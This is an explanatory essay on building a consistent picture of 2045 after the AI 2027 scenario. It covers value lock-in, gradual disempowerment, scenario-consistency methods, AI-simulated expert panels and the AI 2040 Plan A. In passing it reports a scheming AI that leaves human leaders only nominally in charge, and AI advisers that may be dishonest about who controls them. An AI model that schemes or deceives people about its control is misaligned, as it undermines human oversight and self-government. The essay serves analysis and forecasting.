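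Finnveden and colleagues call the arguments about storing information and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AIs could be kept loyal to the original values. They think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens. They say much less about whether anyone would build one. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson complains that the philosopher William MacAskill mixes up different processes, including a stable, immortal power taking over the world and decentralised competition settling on the fittest values. *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about the first, and the institution it describes needs the backing of a large majority of the world's economic and military powers. The slowdown ending comes close to this, with a world government under American control and a treaty-enforcing AI on most of the world's chips.

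Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue on his blog, *Cold Takes*, that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he admitted that his case for lock-in was hand-wavy and had no detailed technical report behind it. He had linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That report fills part of the gap, though nobody can test a claim about millions of years. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) addresses another common objection, that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade.

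An institution in a description of 2045 has to last only about fifteen years from the end of the story, but AIs thinking at forty times human speed would do 600 years of thinking in that time. Finnveden and colleagues expect faster thinking to speed up wars and shifts of power too. They think this could persuade leaders to invest in stability early, just to stay safe and in office during their own lives. They also mention an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, most of the extra stability has to come from loyal AI soldiers and the absence of foreign enemies.

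Interpretation could be the weakest part of the scheme. Suppose Congress gains control of the AIs in the 2030s and instructs them to protect democracy forever. By 2045 people can copy their own minds, and somebody asks whether a copy can vote. A fresh judge from the 2030s would first have to learn how copying had changed society, and its verdict might depend on who explained it. Briefing several judges differently would expose this dependence, but it wouldn't show which verdict was faithful to the original instruction.

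### Influence that fades without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how an institution might keep all its rules while the people in it stop mattering. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because none of them could run without people. Binder's worry about states that no longer need their citizens is one part of this argument. Companies have also needed workers and customers, and ideas have needed human minds to spread. Once AIs can fill these roles, people still have votes and property, but they can no longer put pressure on anyone by refusing to work or fight.

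Each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that replaces them. A ministry lets AI draft its laws because the drafts are better, and many people come to prefer AI songs and AI friends. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep in another. Companies with hardly any human employees can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-written media can make those laws seem normal. Late in the race ending of *AI 2027*, human leaders and managers only appear to be in charge. A scheming AI causes this in the scenario, but Kulveit and colleagues think competition could produce something similar without one.

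One objection is that aligned AIs would warn people. Anyone with a superintelligent adviser could ask how to keep humans in charge, and should get an excellent answer. One reply, following the paper's reasoning, is that countries would still be competing after the warning, so a country that put humans back in charge on its own would fall behind. This reply is good for a world of rival states, but much weaker once there is a world government. A bigger worry in the slowdown ending is that the topics the phone adviser isn't honest about could easily include who controls it.

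Another objection is that owners don't have to work. Retired people own shares and vote at company meetings, so humanity as a whole could retire and stay in charge. But today's retired shareholders rely on courts and police forces staffed by other people. If AIs did those jobs, ownership would be safe only for as long as the AIs' instructions protected it. Lock-in could therefore prevent disempowerment if somebody locked in the right rules early enough, but it could also make disempowerment permanent by preserving elections in which every voter asks an AI what to think. The paper doesn't establish how fast human influence would fade, so a writer cannot use it to decide whether Congress still governs in 2045.

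### What a writer can work out about 2045

Suppose the slowdown ending continues as in the worked example, with Congress in full control of the AIs by the end of 2035. A writer can say a fair amount about who holds power in 2045. No human can order the AIs to break the 2028 deal, so its terms bind every government. Within those terms, whoever can change the AIs' instructions holds power. An uprising without AI help would fail. If Congress is still in control then, the AIs' instructions probably stop anyone else from taking over, including a faction within Congress.

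Much of what is scarce follows too. Nobody in 2045 gets rich by being good at accountancy, because AIs do it for the cost of running them. Anything nobody can copy stays expensive. The deal fixes how much of space belongs to humans, so claims to the best asteroids are worth fighting over even when metal is cheap. A seat on the body that instructs the AIs is worth more than any asteroid. Time with another human might also be expensive, but only if people still prefer it to time with an AI, and we can't work that out from economics.

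The same uncertainty affects most of culture. Hanson could describe an em's working day because competition ruins ems who spend it differently. People on a generous basic income face no such pressure. One town could ban phone advisers and take up medieval farming while people in the next spend their days in simulated wars, and nobody in either would go hungry. So the richer the society, the less a writer can infer from its economy about what people want and how they live. Their beliefs may depend on what their AIs tell them, which the writer also has to invent.

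## Checking that the parts fit together

A writer who invents the politics, economy and customs of 2045 one at a time may produce parts that contradict each other. Suppose the chapter on work has most adults unemployed because AIs do nearly everything. In the chapter on politics, the basic income is still at its 2029 level because the owners of the machines fought off every increase. The chapter on city life has crowded shops and families who buy new furniture every spring. Each chapter is believable alone, but if the first two are true, most families would have little money for the shopping described in the third.

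Contradictions also appear between events at different dates. For example, inspectors use a reliable lie detector to question a head of government in 2033, but in 2041 the plot depends on a minister having hidden a datacentre for six years. The writer invented the lie detector to make the treaty believable, then forgot about it when writing the minister's story.

Adding a fact could fix either world. The shops might serve a few thousand very rich families, and ministers might have exempted themselves from questioning. But each new fact has its own consequences. A city built for a few thousand shoppers, for example, wouldn't be crowded. Noticing a conflict is harder than fixing it, because a hundred facts about 2045 make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, far too many to check by rereading. Scenario researchers have therefore developed methods for testing internal consistency, which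 means that no part of an imagined world makes another part impossible or implausible.

### Striking out what cannot coexist

The simplest of these methods is morphological analysis. Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, used it in the 1940s to search through possible jet engine designs, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy problems. The analyst lists the main dimensions of the world, called descriptors, and gives each one a few possible states. For example, the descriptor "who controls advanced AI" might have the states Congress, a small committee and nobody. A combination takes one state from each descriptor. The analyst then looks for pairs of states that cannot coexist and throws out every combination that contains such a pair.

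Ten descriptors with three states each make 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Reading them at one a minute would take about 123 eight-hour days. Checking pairs is quicker, because the 45 pairs of descriptors have nine pairs of states each, or 405 in total. Each pair of states the analyst rules out removes a ninth of the original combinations. Ruling out 40 pairs at random would leave about 400 combinations on average. More would remain in practice, because real contradictions tend to cluster around a few descriptors.

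Ritchey distinguishes pairs that contradict each other by definition, pairs that conflict with how the world works, and pairs that somebody rules out as undesirable. Someone building a long-range world should keep the last group separate, because an undesirable combination is still possible.

Checking pairs would not catch the crowded shops, because mass unemployment, a frozen basic income and booming demand conflict only when all three occur together. Mass unemployment can coexist with a frozen basic income, which leaves people poor, or with booming demand if the basic income is generous. A frozen basic income can coexist with booming demand if most people have jobs. The analyst could check triplets as well, but ten descriptors with three states each have 3,240 of them. Striking out combinations also treats each one as either possible or impossible, whereas most facts about a society only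 make others somewhat more or less likely.

### Adding up the influences

Cross-impact balances handle both problems. The method comes from ZIRIUS, a research centre at the University of Stuttgart, and Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published it in 2006. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* recommends methods of this kind for subjects that people understand only qualitatively and that are too complex to work through in their heads, which is a fair description of the 2040s.

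The analyst again starts with descriptors and states, and scores how strongly each state promotes or hinders each state of every other descriptor, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a combination, the analyst takes one descriptor at a time and adds up the scores that each of its states receives from the chosen states of all the other descriptors. The combination is consistent if the chosen state of every descriptor has the highest total or ties for it.

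Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, write this as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the total for state l of descriptor j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i, zᵢ → j, l), summed over every descriptor i except j

Here zᵢ is the chosen state of descriptor i, and C is the score for that state's influence on state l of descriptor j. A combination passes if θ(j, zⱼ) ≥ θ(j, l) for every descriptor j and every possible state l of that descriptor.

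The example below describes 2045 in an extension of the slowdown ending, using four descriptors with two states each. That gives 16 combinations of states and 48 scores, which are all invented. Each cell holds two scores, one for each state named at the top of its column. For instance, control by Congress promotes a growing basic income (+2) and hinders a frozen one (−2).

| Influence of this state | on control: Congress / committee | on paid work: most adults / few | on basic income: grows / frozen | on consumer demand: booming / flat |
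|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress controls the AIs | – | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | 0 / 0 |
| A committee controls the AIs | – | −2 / +2 | −2 / +2 | 0 / 0 |
| Most adults have paid work | +2 / −2 | – | −1 / +1 | +2 / −2 |
| Few adults have paid work | −1 / +1 | – | +1 / −1 | −2 / +2 |
| Basic income grows with output | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 | – | +3 / −3 |
| Basic income frozen at its 2029 level | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | – | −1 / +1 |
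| Consumer demand booming | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |
| Consumer demand flat | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – |

Every score needs a reason. Congress slightly favours paid work because it can reserve jobs for humans by law. A growing basic income reduces paid work because people can afford to turn down bad jobs. It also helps Congress because people with secure incomes have the time and money to organise. Booming demand has no effect on paid work because robots make the extra goods.

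In one possible world, Congress controls the AIs, few adults have paid work, the basic income grows and demand is booming. Booming demand gets −2 from the shortage of paid work and +3 from the growing basic income, a total of +1. Flat demand gets +2 and −3 from the same two sources, a total of −1, so booming demand scores higher. The chosen states also score highest in the other three descriptors.

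The world with the crowded shops differs in that a committee controls the AIs and the basic income is frozen. Booming demand now gets −2 and −1, a total of −3, while flat demand gets +3. So the combination fails, even though each of its other three states is the best-supported option.

| Descriptor | Congress world: chosen state and total | Total of the other state | Committee world: chosen state and total | Total of the other state |
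|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the AIs | Congress, +1 | −1 | Committee, +2 | −2 |
| Paid work | Few adults, +1 | −1 | Few adults, +1 | −1 |
| Basic income | Grows, +3 | −3 | Frozen, +1 | −1 |
| Consumer demand | Booming, +1 | −1 | Booming, −3 | +3 |

Only two of the 16 combinations pass: the Congress world and the committee world with flat demand. If the writer still wants a committee, a frozen basic income and crowded shops, the demand has to come from something outside the table. A fifth descriptor for how much the owners spend might provide it.

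Analysts can also use the scores to work out where an inconsistent world would go. They move every descriptor to its best-supported state at the same time, add up the scores again, and repeat. The committee world with booming demand settles after one step, when demand goes flat. The same world under Congress never settles. In the next round a committee takes over, most adults find work, the basic income starts to grow and demand collapses. The round after that reverses all four changes. No real society would flip back and forth like this, but a writer can take the result as a sign that a Congress presiding over unemployment and a frozen basic income would face several pressures to change.

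Whether the Congress world passes depends on doubtful scores for how a growing basic income affects demand. If its influence on booming demand is +1 instead of +3, and its influence on flat demand is −1, the Congress world fails and the same world with flat demand passes. There is a real argument for that change, because by 2045 people might have received so much that they struggle to want more.

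Adding scores can also mislead when causes work only in combination. Ross and Ross, whose example is Germany's energy transition, include a special rule for one such case, in which fast permits help the electricity grid more if the public also accepts new infrastructure. A deeper limitation is that the method is designed to find worlds in balance. Ross and Ross acknowledge that current versions do not model breaks from one regime to another, and a society in the middle of an industrial explosion may spend all of the 2030s out of balance. A failed test is therefore more informative for 2045 than for 2031, when half the institutions may be in transition.

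### Where 810 judgements come from

Ten descriptors with three states each need 810 scores. That is twice the number of pairs in morphological analysis, because the influence of control on income is scored separately from the influence of income on control. At two minutes a score, one person would need 27 hours. Using two states per descriptor would cut the number of scores to 360.

The scores can come from published research, from experts or stakeholders, or from what Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* calls experienced estimation. The institute, a Canadian research centre that studies how global crises interact, used the method to describe possible worlds in 2040. Its *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) describes a model with 11 descriptors and 45 states, which make about four million combinations and require more than 1,800 scores. The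 institute's own team set the scores.

A zero in that table can mean that one state hardly affects another, that its effects cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. Adding up the scores treats the team's uncertainty as no influence. This matters more for a world with superintelligence, where nobody knows the answers to many of the 810 questions. Someone scoring such a world should mark those cells separately and try them at +2 and −2 to see whether the conclusion changes.

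For an extension of *AI 2027*, some scores can come from the scenario's own claims, some from economic models, and some from history, which offers evidence on questions such as whether rulers who don't need taxpayers treat them worse. Other scores have almost no evidence behind them, such as how a generation of honest advisers on people's phones would affect religion. Writers who do their own scoring also have a favourite world, and it is easy to raise a +1 to a +2 when that world is about to fail the check. It is safer to write down all the scores and reasons before adding anything up, or to have someone who hasn't read the story do the scoring.

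### What climate researchers learned

Climate researchers have the most experience combining written stories with numbers. They need to estimate how much carbon people will emit by 2100, which depends on population, technology and politics, and their models can calculate only some of this. In 2001 the environmental scientist Joseph Alcamo described an approach that became known as story and simulation. A group of experts and officials drafts storylines, and others translate these into inputs for a model, such as birth rates and energy prices. Modellers run the model and send back the results, and the group revises its stories where they conflict with the results. They repeat this process until the stories and numbers match.

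Alcamo later pointed out two weaknesses: a different group would probably write different storylines, and turning words into numbers depends on who does it. Ross and Ross make the same complaint a generation later, saying that the numbers in a model are often only loosely tied to the story they are meant to represent.

The best-known stories of this kind are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which climate researchers have used since the 2010s. Each of the five describes a different future to 2100: sustainable development, a continuation of present trends, regional rivalry, deep inequality, or rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Each comes with figures for population, education, urbanisation and economic growth. Teams with different models then calculate energy use, land use and emissions.

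Joining the two exposed a conflict that might have gone unnoticed in the words alone. In the story of regional rivalry, none of the models could produce a pathway that limited warming to about two degrees. Population grows quickly in that story, technology spreads slowly and governments hardly cooperate. This doesn't prove that such a world could never meet the target, because the result depends on how the teams translated "rivalry" into policy. But a novelist who wants hostile blocs and a stable climate in the same book needs to explain how they can coexist. For a world with a robot economy, the growth equation and the income accounts can serve as the same kind of check as the climate model.

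Researchers also used cross-impact balances to test the emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, published in 2000. They found that the four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and that the set underrepresented highly carbon-intensive development. So consistency checks can find scenarios that experts overlooked, as well as faults in the ones they wrote. However, the researchers did this work after China's coal use had risen sharply, which may have influenced their scores.

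The researchers also applied the method to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways. The main benefit came from adding variables to the table that the numerical models lacked, such as the quality of government, which showed behaviour that had not been obvious from the models. The same is likely with AI, because economists' models cover investment and wages, while much of the story depends on whether people trust their advisers.

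Climate researchers also needed to connect worlds of different sizes, such as a global story and a regional one. One solution is to split a large table into smaller linked tables. Twenty descriptors with three states each need 3,420 scores in a single table, but only 1,620 in two tables of ten, plus a few for the links. Someone describing a town in 2045 could use one table for the superpowers and another for the town, linked only by the basic income and the rules for phone advisers.

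### How two policy teams chose their AI worlds

The Centre for Future Generations and the British government both used morphological analysis to choose scenarios for policymakers. *The future of AI*, from the Centre, presents five scenarios on two axes: whether automated AI research leads to fast or gradual progress, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. In "Big AI", for example, either digital workers power economic growth, or a handful of firms become too powerful for governments to challenge.

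The Centre for Future Generations says it began its scenarios with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It framed each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a treaty restricts AI development, which gave 512 combinations of answers. The team ruled out pairs and triplets of answers that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. Twenty experts then commented on the draft scenarios. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long stand-off was just as plausible, so the team wrote both endings for the Arms Race scenario.

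The published account gives four exclusion rules. One removes worlds with an arms race but no automated AI research, on the assumption that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without such research. That assumption is debatable, since governments might also race for better drones or surveillance.

Two of the other rules don't match the Centre's own definitions. The Centre says it left out worlds where powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because worlds with misuse matter more for policy. But the printed rule excludes worlds that combine open models with inadequate guardrails, which are the ones it wanted to keep. Under another rule, one developer cannot be a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors, while the American lead over China is narrow. The Centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year, but explains the rule as if it meant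 at least a year, which would remove the contradiction. Even with the correct definition, both conditions can hold if the front-runner is Chinese. These may only be slips in the write-up, but a consistency check can easily contain inconsistencies of its own, so it helps to publish the rules.

The four rules would leave 210 of the 512 combinations, so the team did most of the narrowing by grouping similar worlds and deciding which ones policymakers needed to see. The team also dropped factors that mainly follow from others, including job losses and how many people use AI. That makes sense for a short list of scenarios, but job losses and everyday AI use are a large part of the subject for anyone describing 2045.

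The British scenarios come from the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. For the first set, drawn up in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, the office chose five critical uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each. Of the 32 combinations, 13 passed the consistency check. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the scenarios. It treats job losses and adoption as separate uncertainties, making six in all, and scores each from 1 to 5.

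| | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Nine yes-or-no questions, presented on two axes | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation |
| Possible combinations | 512 | 32 in the 2023 set, 15,625 with six scores from 1 to 5 |
| Consistency check | Staff struck out pairs and triplets, and 20 experts reviewed drafts | In 2023, analysts compared every outcome with every other, and experts voted on the survivors |
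| Scenarios | Five, with two endings each | Five |
| Horizon | 2029 to 2032, depending on the scenario | 2030, with a short outlook to 2040 |
| Probabilities | None | None |

The British outlooks to 2040 are among the few official attempts to describe what follows the end of an AI scenario, though each contains only a few points. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows after 2028. If companies still struggle to use AI after 2030, AI's economic effect by 2040 could resemble that of computers in the 1990s. If researchers find a new design for AI, institutions could be unprepared for it. China could also overtake the United States.

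Two simplifications in the British set would cause problems in a longer story. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that policies can be tested fairly. That works up to 2030, but it is hard to believe that a government would let mass unemployment continue until 2040 without responding. The office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption, though it admits that low trust, legal barriers or limited access could prevent this. None of the five scenarios therefore clearly covers a world with superhuman AI where courts and hospitals are slow to adopt it, although *AI 2027*'s critics would consider that one of the more likely outcomes.

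### Language models as experts and proofreaders

A language model can fill in 810 cells in an afternoon, and Ross and Ross used one instead of human experts to study Germany's energy transition to 2050. Gemini 3 Flash Preview simulated all five members of an expert panel, with instructions to argue before agreeing. The simulated panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, scored all 1,890 influences between those states, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

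A program then ran the calculation 10,000 times in five-year steps from 2025. Each time, it varied the scores randomly, by more where the panel had been less confident. A world that passes in most runs therefore does not depend on a single doubtful +3. Next, the model role-played ten stakeholders, who picked one of four candidate futures, and three modelling experts, who turned it into figures. Readers can look up the reason for any score in the records of all these discussions, which exceed 250,000 words.

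The German example also shows why a consistent world can still make a poor story, as Ross and Ross warn. In the chosen future, policy becomes stricter and the carbon price rises in 2045, and public acceptance falls by 2050. Public acceptance changes at random between periods in the calculation, so the higher price didn't cause the fall, though any reader would assume it did. The written summary also describes a decisive shift in 2035, while the underlying emissions figures stay flat through 2040.

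Smaller questions make it easier to test whether simulated experts give the same answers as real ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared panels of five simulated experts with human experts who had estimated how much AI would help cyberattackers. The simulated panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but differed from them on counts, such as the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that its simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%.

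The same comparison also found a problem that matters more here. The models' answers were each close to the human figure, but together they did not imply, as the human experts' answers did, that risk rises steadily as AI becomes able to do harder tasks. The 810 scores in a table of cross-impacts could likewise each be sensible but inconsistent with one another. The simulated experts may also have disagreed with one another less than real experts do. Five characters played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so averaging their answers removes fewer errors than averaging those of five people. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy about 2045, because the humans have no track record on forecasts for that year either.

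Language models have also done poorly at storytelling and proofreading. Researchers at Microsoft and the Singapore University of Technology and Design gave a range of models 2,000 writing prompts and used an automated checker to find contradictions in the resulting long stories. *Lost in Stories* (2026) reports that the most common errors concerned facts and timing, and that errors tended to appear around the middle. Someone who asks a model to fill in 2031 to 2044 between a fixed beginning and a fixed end should therefore check the middle years most carefully.

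Asking a model whether a story makes sense may not help much. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) tested models on pairs of coherent and incoherent stories. The models' internal signals reliably distinguished the two, but the ratings they gave when asked did not separate them well. Rewording the question didn't solve the problem, and neither did using models that reason at length before answering. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which tests whether models can find plot holes, also reports critical gaps in how well models understand stories. It defines plot holes only as contradictions between things the story states explicitly. The crowded shops would be harder to catch, because the story never states that shoppers need money.

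These tests used models from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. For now, asking a model a narrow question is probably safer than asking it to rate the whole draft. For example, a writer could give it three entries from the state table and ask who pays for the furniture. None of these studies tested that approach, but a wrong answer to such a narrow question is easy to spot.

### Rules that hold from one year to the next

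Most consistency methods can show that the parts of a scenario fit together at a single date, such as 2045, but not that any series of events leads there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) addresses this with a program that generates sequences of events without a language model. The analyst describes the starting situation, what each actor wants, and which events are possible under which conditions. The program then finds every outcome that the actors can reach within a limited number of events.

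Their running example, loosely based on the 1973 oil crisis, shows why checking each event separately isn't enough. An oil cartel can impose an embargo only while its members cooperate, but it can split at any time. Each event passes its own check, yet if the cartel splits during an embargo, the story has a divided cartel enforcing a joint embargo. The analyst could add a condition to every event that might divide the cartel, but it is simpler to state one rule, that an embargo always requires a united cartel, and have the program check it at every step.

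Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. These countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 possible combinations of wars. With a limit of five events, the program produced eight scenarios, in which five of the pairs went to war. Three wars actually broke out among the six countries in the next five years, and each appears at the end of a scenario. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, since anyone following the news could have named some hostile pairs. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars had started. In a second test, on shipping, the program found the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

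A writer can use this idea without the software by keeping a short list of "always" rules next to the state table. In the worked example, one rule could be that machines running on treaty chips always refuse orders that break the 2028 deal. Checking the first draft against that rule would have revealed a conflict at the land registry in 2032, before the writer had planned a mutiny in the asteroid belt.

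## Working back from a chosen end: AI 2040 and other planned futures

Rules that a program checks at every step keep a history free of contradictions, but they don't steer it toward a chosen end. Many people who want a picture of 2045 already know roughly what they want in it. A policy planner, for example, may want a 2045 in which people still govern themselves, and needs to know what that would require in 2030. Writing forward from 2030 is a slow way to find out. When Kokotajlo's group wrote *AI 2027* by working forward, the first ending they reached was human extinction.

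John Robinson, a Canadian researcher on energy and sustainability, introduced the term "backcasting" in 1982. In backcasting, the analyst describes a future that people want, then works backwards to the present to find out whether it is physically possible and which policies would lead to it. Suppose a country wants no gas heating in 2050, and a boiler lasts 20 years (an invented figure). Working backwards gives deadlines that a forecast of boiler sales would not. Builders have to install the last gas boiler by 2030, so by then there must be enough heat pumps and enough people who can fit them, and training has to start a few years earlier.

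Forward writing starts from a fixed point, and the writer works out the ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next. Backcasting fixes the ending instead, so the writer has to work out what it would take to get there. Forward writers can typically go wrong by drifting into a future that nobody finds useful, while a backcaster can choose a path whose steps are all possible but include one that nobody has a reason to take.

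Writers using the two methods also notice different things. In the worked example that extended the slowdown ending, the first draft gave every adult a claim to land in space, and only a later scene revealed that the land registry would have rejected some of the claims. A backcaster would start from a 2045 in which the registry works and ask what that requires. Among other things, the registry's computers must accept the claims, and this would lead the backcaster directly to the secret terms of the 2028 deal. The backcaster would then have to find someone with a motive to publish those terms before the registry opens.

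### What AI 2040 recommends and what it predicts

The main example for AI is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its scenario, Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040 and reach it safely. In the post announcing it, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) put the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 if the two governments had not acted.

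AI Futures Project recommends the plan but does not expect governments to adopt it. The scenario's account of what happens after they adopt it is meant as a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the convention in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and thwarts the Americans when that serves their own interests.

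This makes Plan A a hybrid, because its writers chose the outcome and one country's decisions, then worked out the rest by writing forward. China's agreement, for instance, has to be believable. Alexander reports that the group thinks it is, because China shares many of the American worries and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

Anyone who borrows from the scenario has to separate its recommendations from its predictions. The offer to China is a recommendation, and the growth that follows is a prediction. The payment that every American later receives is both, since voters have to choose it and the economy has to be able to afford it. The predictions are also conditional on the plan, so they can't be tested if no government adopts it.

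### From the 2029 deal to superintelligence

Kokotajlo set out four principles behind the deal in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026. The first three are to buy time by banning rapid intelligence explosions, to publish everything that happens in the data centres that train AIs while keeping those that serve customers private, and to make it possible for many companies in many countries to catch up with the leaders. The first two would largely bring about the third.

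The last principle is that progress should be reversible. If the deal broke down after several years, both sides would have far more computing power than when they signed it, and a new race would be faster than the one they stopped. Each side therefore has to be able to destroy the other's new data centres. One way is to give the rival a kill switch. Another is to build the data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

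The table follows the scenario from 2027 to 2040. Some entries come from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan. The number of AI agents comes from Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the scenario.

| Date | What happens in Plan A | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | AI disrupts some professions, and becomes the main issue in the 2028 election | 80,000 Hours |
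| 2029 | The United States and China pause new models and keep using existing ones | ITmedia |
| 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium to manage AI development | ITmedia |
| 2032–2033 | The economy grows by about 85% a year | 80,000 Hours |
| 2033 | 60 million AI agents run continuously at 20 times human speed | Webull |
| 2035 | AIs as good as top human experts do about 85% of all labour, and growth reaches about 100% a year | ITmedia |
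| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs | 80,000 Hours |
| 2035–2039 | The limit on AI capability stays in place while researchers work on alignment | ITmedia |
| 2040 | Governments give aligned AIs the final say over weapons, and superintelligence follows | Astral Codex Ten |

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. About half of all Americans, counting children and pensioners, have a job today. If only 8% have one in 2036, roughly five sixths of the jobs have gone, which fits with AIs doing 85% of the labour. The 60 million agents run around the clock at 20 times human speed, so they do as many hours of work as five billion people with 40-hour weeks. That is more than the world's present workforce, which makes the loss of jobs soon afterwards unsurprising.

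A world whose economy steadily doubles every year also needs a reason why growth doesn't keep accelerating, and Plan A includes one. Countries agree to cap growth at one doubling a year by trading a limited number of permits for computing power. The motive, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that if the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage within ten years and could easily crush its rival. The fastest growth happens only in special economic zones that all parties monitor.

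### Why 2040?

The date in AI 2040 follows mostly from an estimate about hidden chips. The two governments trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power supplies that data centres need. According to Alexander, the group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. It then assumes that each side cheats as much as it can and trains a secret military AI on the remaining 1.5%. That project would take somewhat more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, so a deal made in 2029 has until about 2040 to achieve its purpose.

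Two other considerations support the same conclusion. Arms control agreements tend to decay. The American and Russian START treaties lasted a few decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university computer can train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't find every machine capable of doing so.

These arguments support a deadline of a decade or two, not 2040 exactly. Alexander admits that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover to aligned AIs only for the sake of the story. If those AIs wanted until 2100 to be sure of the next step, he thinks people should give them that time.

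A writer could use the tension between the pause and the hidden project. 80,000 Hours reports that the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but the hidden project would keep running during that time. If researchers still had no solution in 2041, the two governments would have to choose between releasing an AI they didn't trust and waiting while a secret rival caught up.

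### Following the citizens' dividend

In Plan A, the American government pays everyone a citizens' dividend out of the income from AIs and robots. Astral Codex Ten gives $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the extreme fall in prices. ITmedia and Webull put the 2035 payment at about $1 million. The government ties the dividend to computing power because most other goods are becoming so cheap.

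The payment depends on how fast the economy grows. A reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues quoted a footnote from the scenario that has world output rising about 200-fold during the 2030s. (The footnote's wording was "200x orders of magnitude", which the reader suspected was a typo.) If the economy grows by 10% in 2030 and 30% in 2031, both invented figures, and by 85% in each of the next eight years, output rises 196-fold, so the 85% is consistent with the 200-fold figure.

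If American output starts at about $33 trillion in 2029 and follows this path, it reaches about $160 trillion in 2033 and $550 trillion in 2035. Paying $25,000 to each of about 340 million Americans in 2033 would cost $8.5 trillion, or 5% of that year's output. In 2035, paying each of them $1 million would cost $340 trillion, or just over 60% of output. Paying $1.6 million each would cost $544 trillion, or almost all of it.

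An economy cannot consume everything it makes and still grow by 85% a year. With the growth equation and machine productivity used earlier for yearly doubling, about 45% of output would have to go into new machines, leaving at most 55% for everything else. Americans would therefore have to invest at least a tenth of the smaller dividend, or more than two fifths of the larger one. The gap could be narrower because the American economy might outgrow the world average, or because the scenario might adjust the dividend and total output differently for falling prices.

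If the figures are roughly right, a family of four would receive $4 million or more in 2035 and lend much of it back to the robot economy. By 2040, ordinary households could own a large share of the machines, which the word "dividend" doesn't convey. A writer extending Plan A would have to choose between this society and a very different one in which people live on a monthly allowance.

### What the supplements fill in

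Plan A comes with a list of frequently asked questions, a summary of how it solves the five biggest problems, and 15 supplements. Several of the supplements cover issues that *AI 2027*'s endings left open.

| Gap in *AI 2027*'s endings | What Plan A adds | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can evade the chip treaty | An estimate of how many chips could stay hidden and how long a secret project would take | *Covert AI Projects* |
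| How inspectors would know | Monitoring devices that would take a year or two to develop | *Verification Plan* |
| Why growth is so fast and who benefits | An economic model, with a dividend tied to computing power | *Economics of Plan A* |
| Whether people can trust their AI advisers | A range of forecasting tools that voters, politicians and journalists consult | *AI for Epistemics* |
| How alignment comes about | Years of research by AIs in guarded data centres, ideally leading to a new kind of AI whose alignment people can prove | *Alignment Roadmap* |
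| Who owns space | Auctions for galaxies | *Space Governance Plan* |

Another supplement, *Plan A Assumptions*, is the kind of document that Dewar told planners to write and show to outsiders. Others cover how fast AI would improve, how the deal might decline and how the plan compares with its alternatives.

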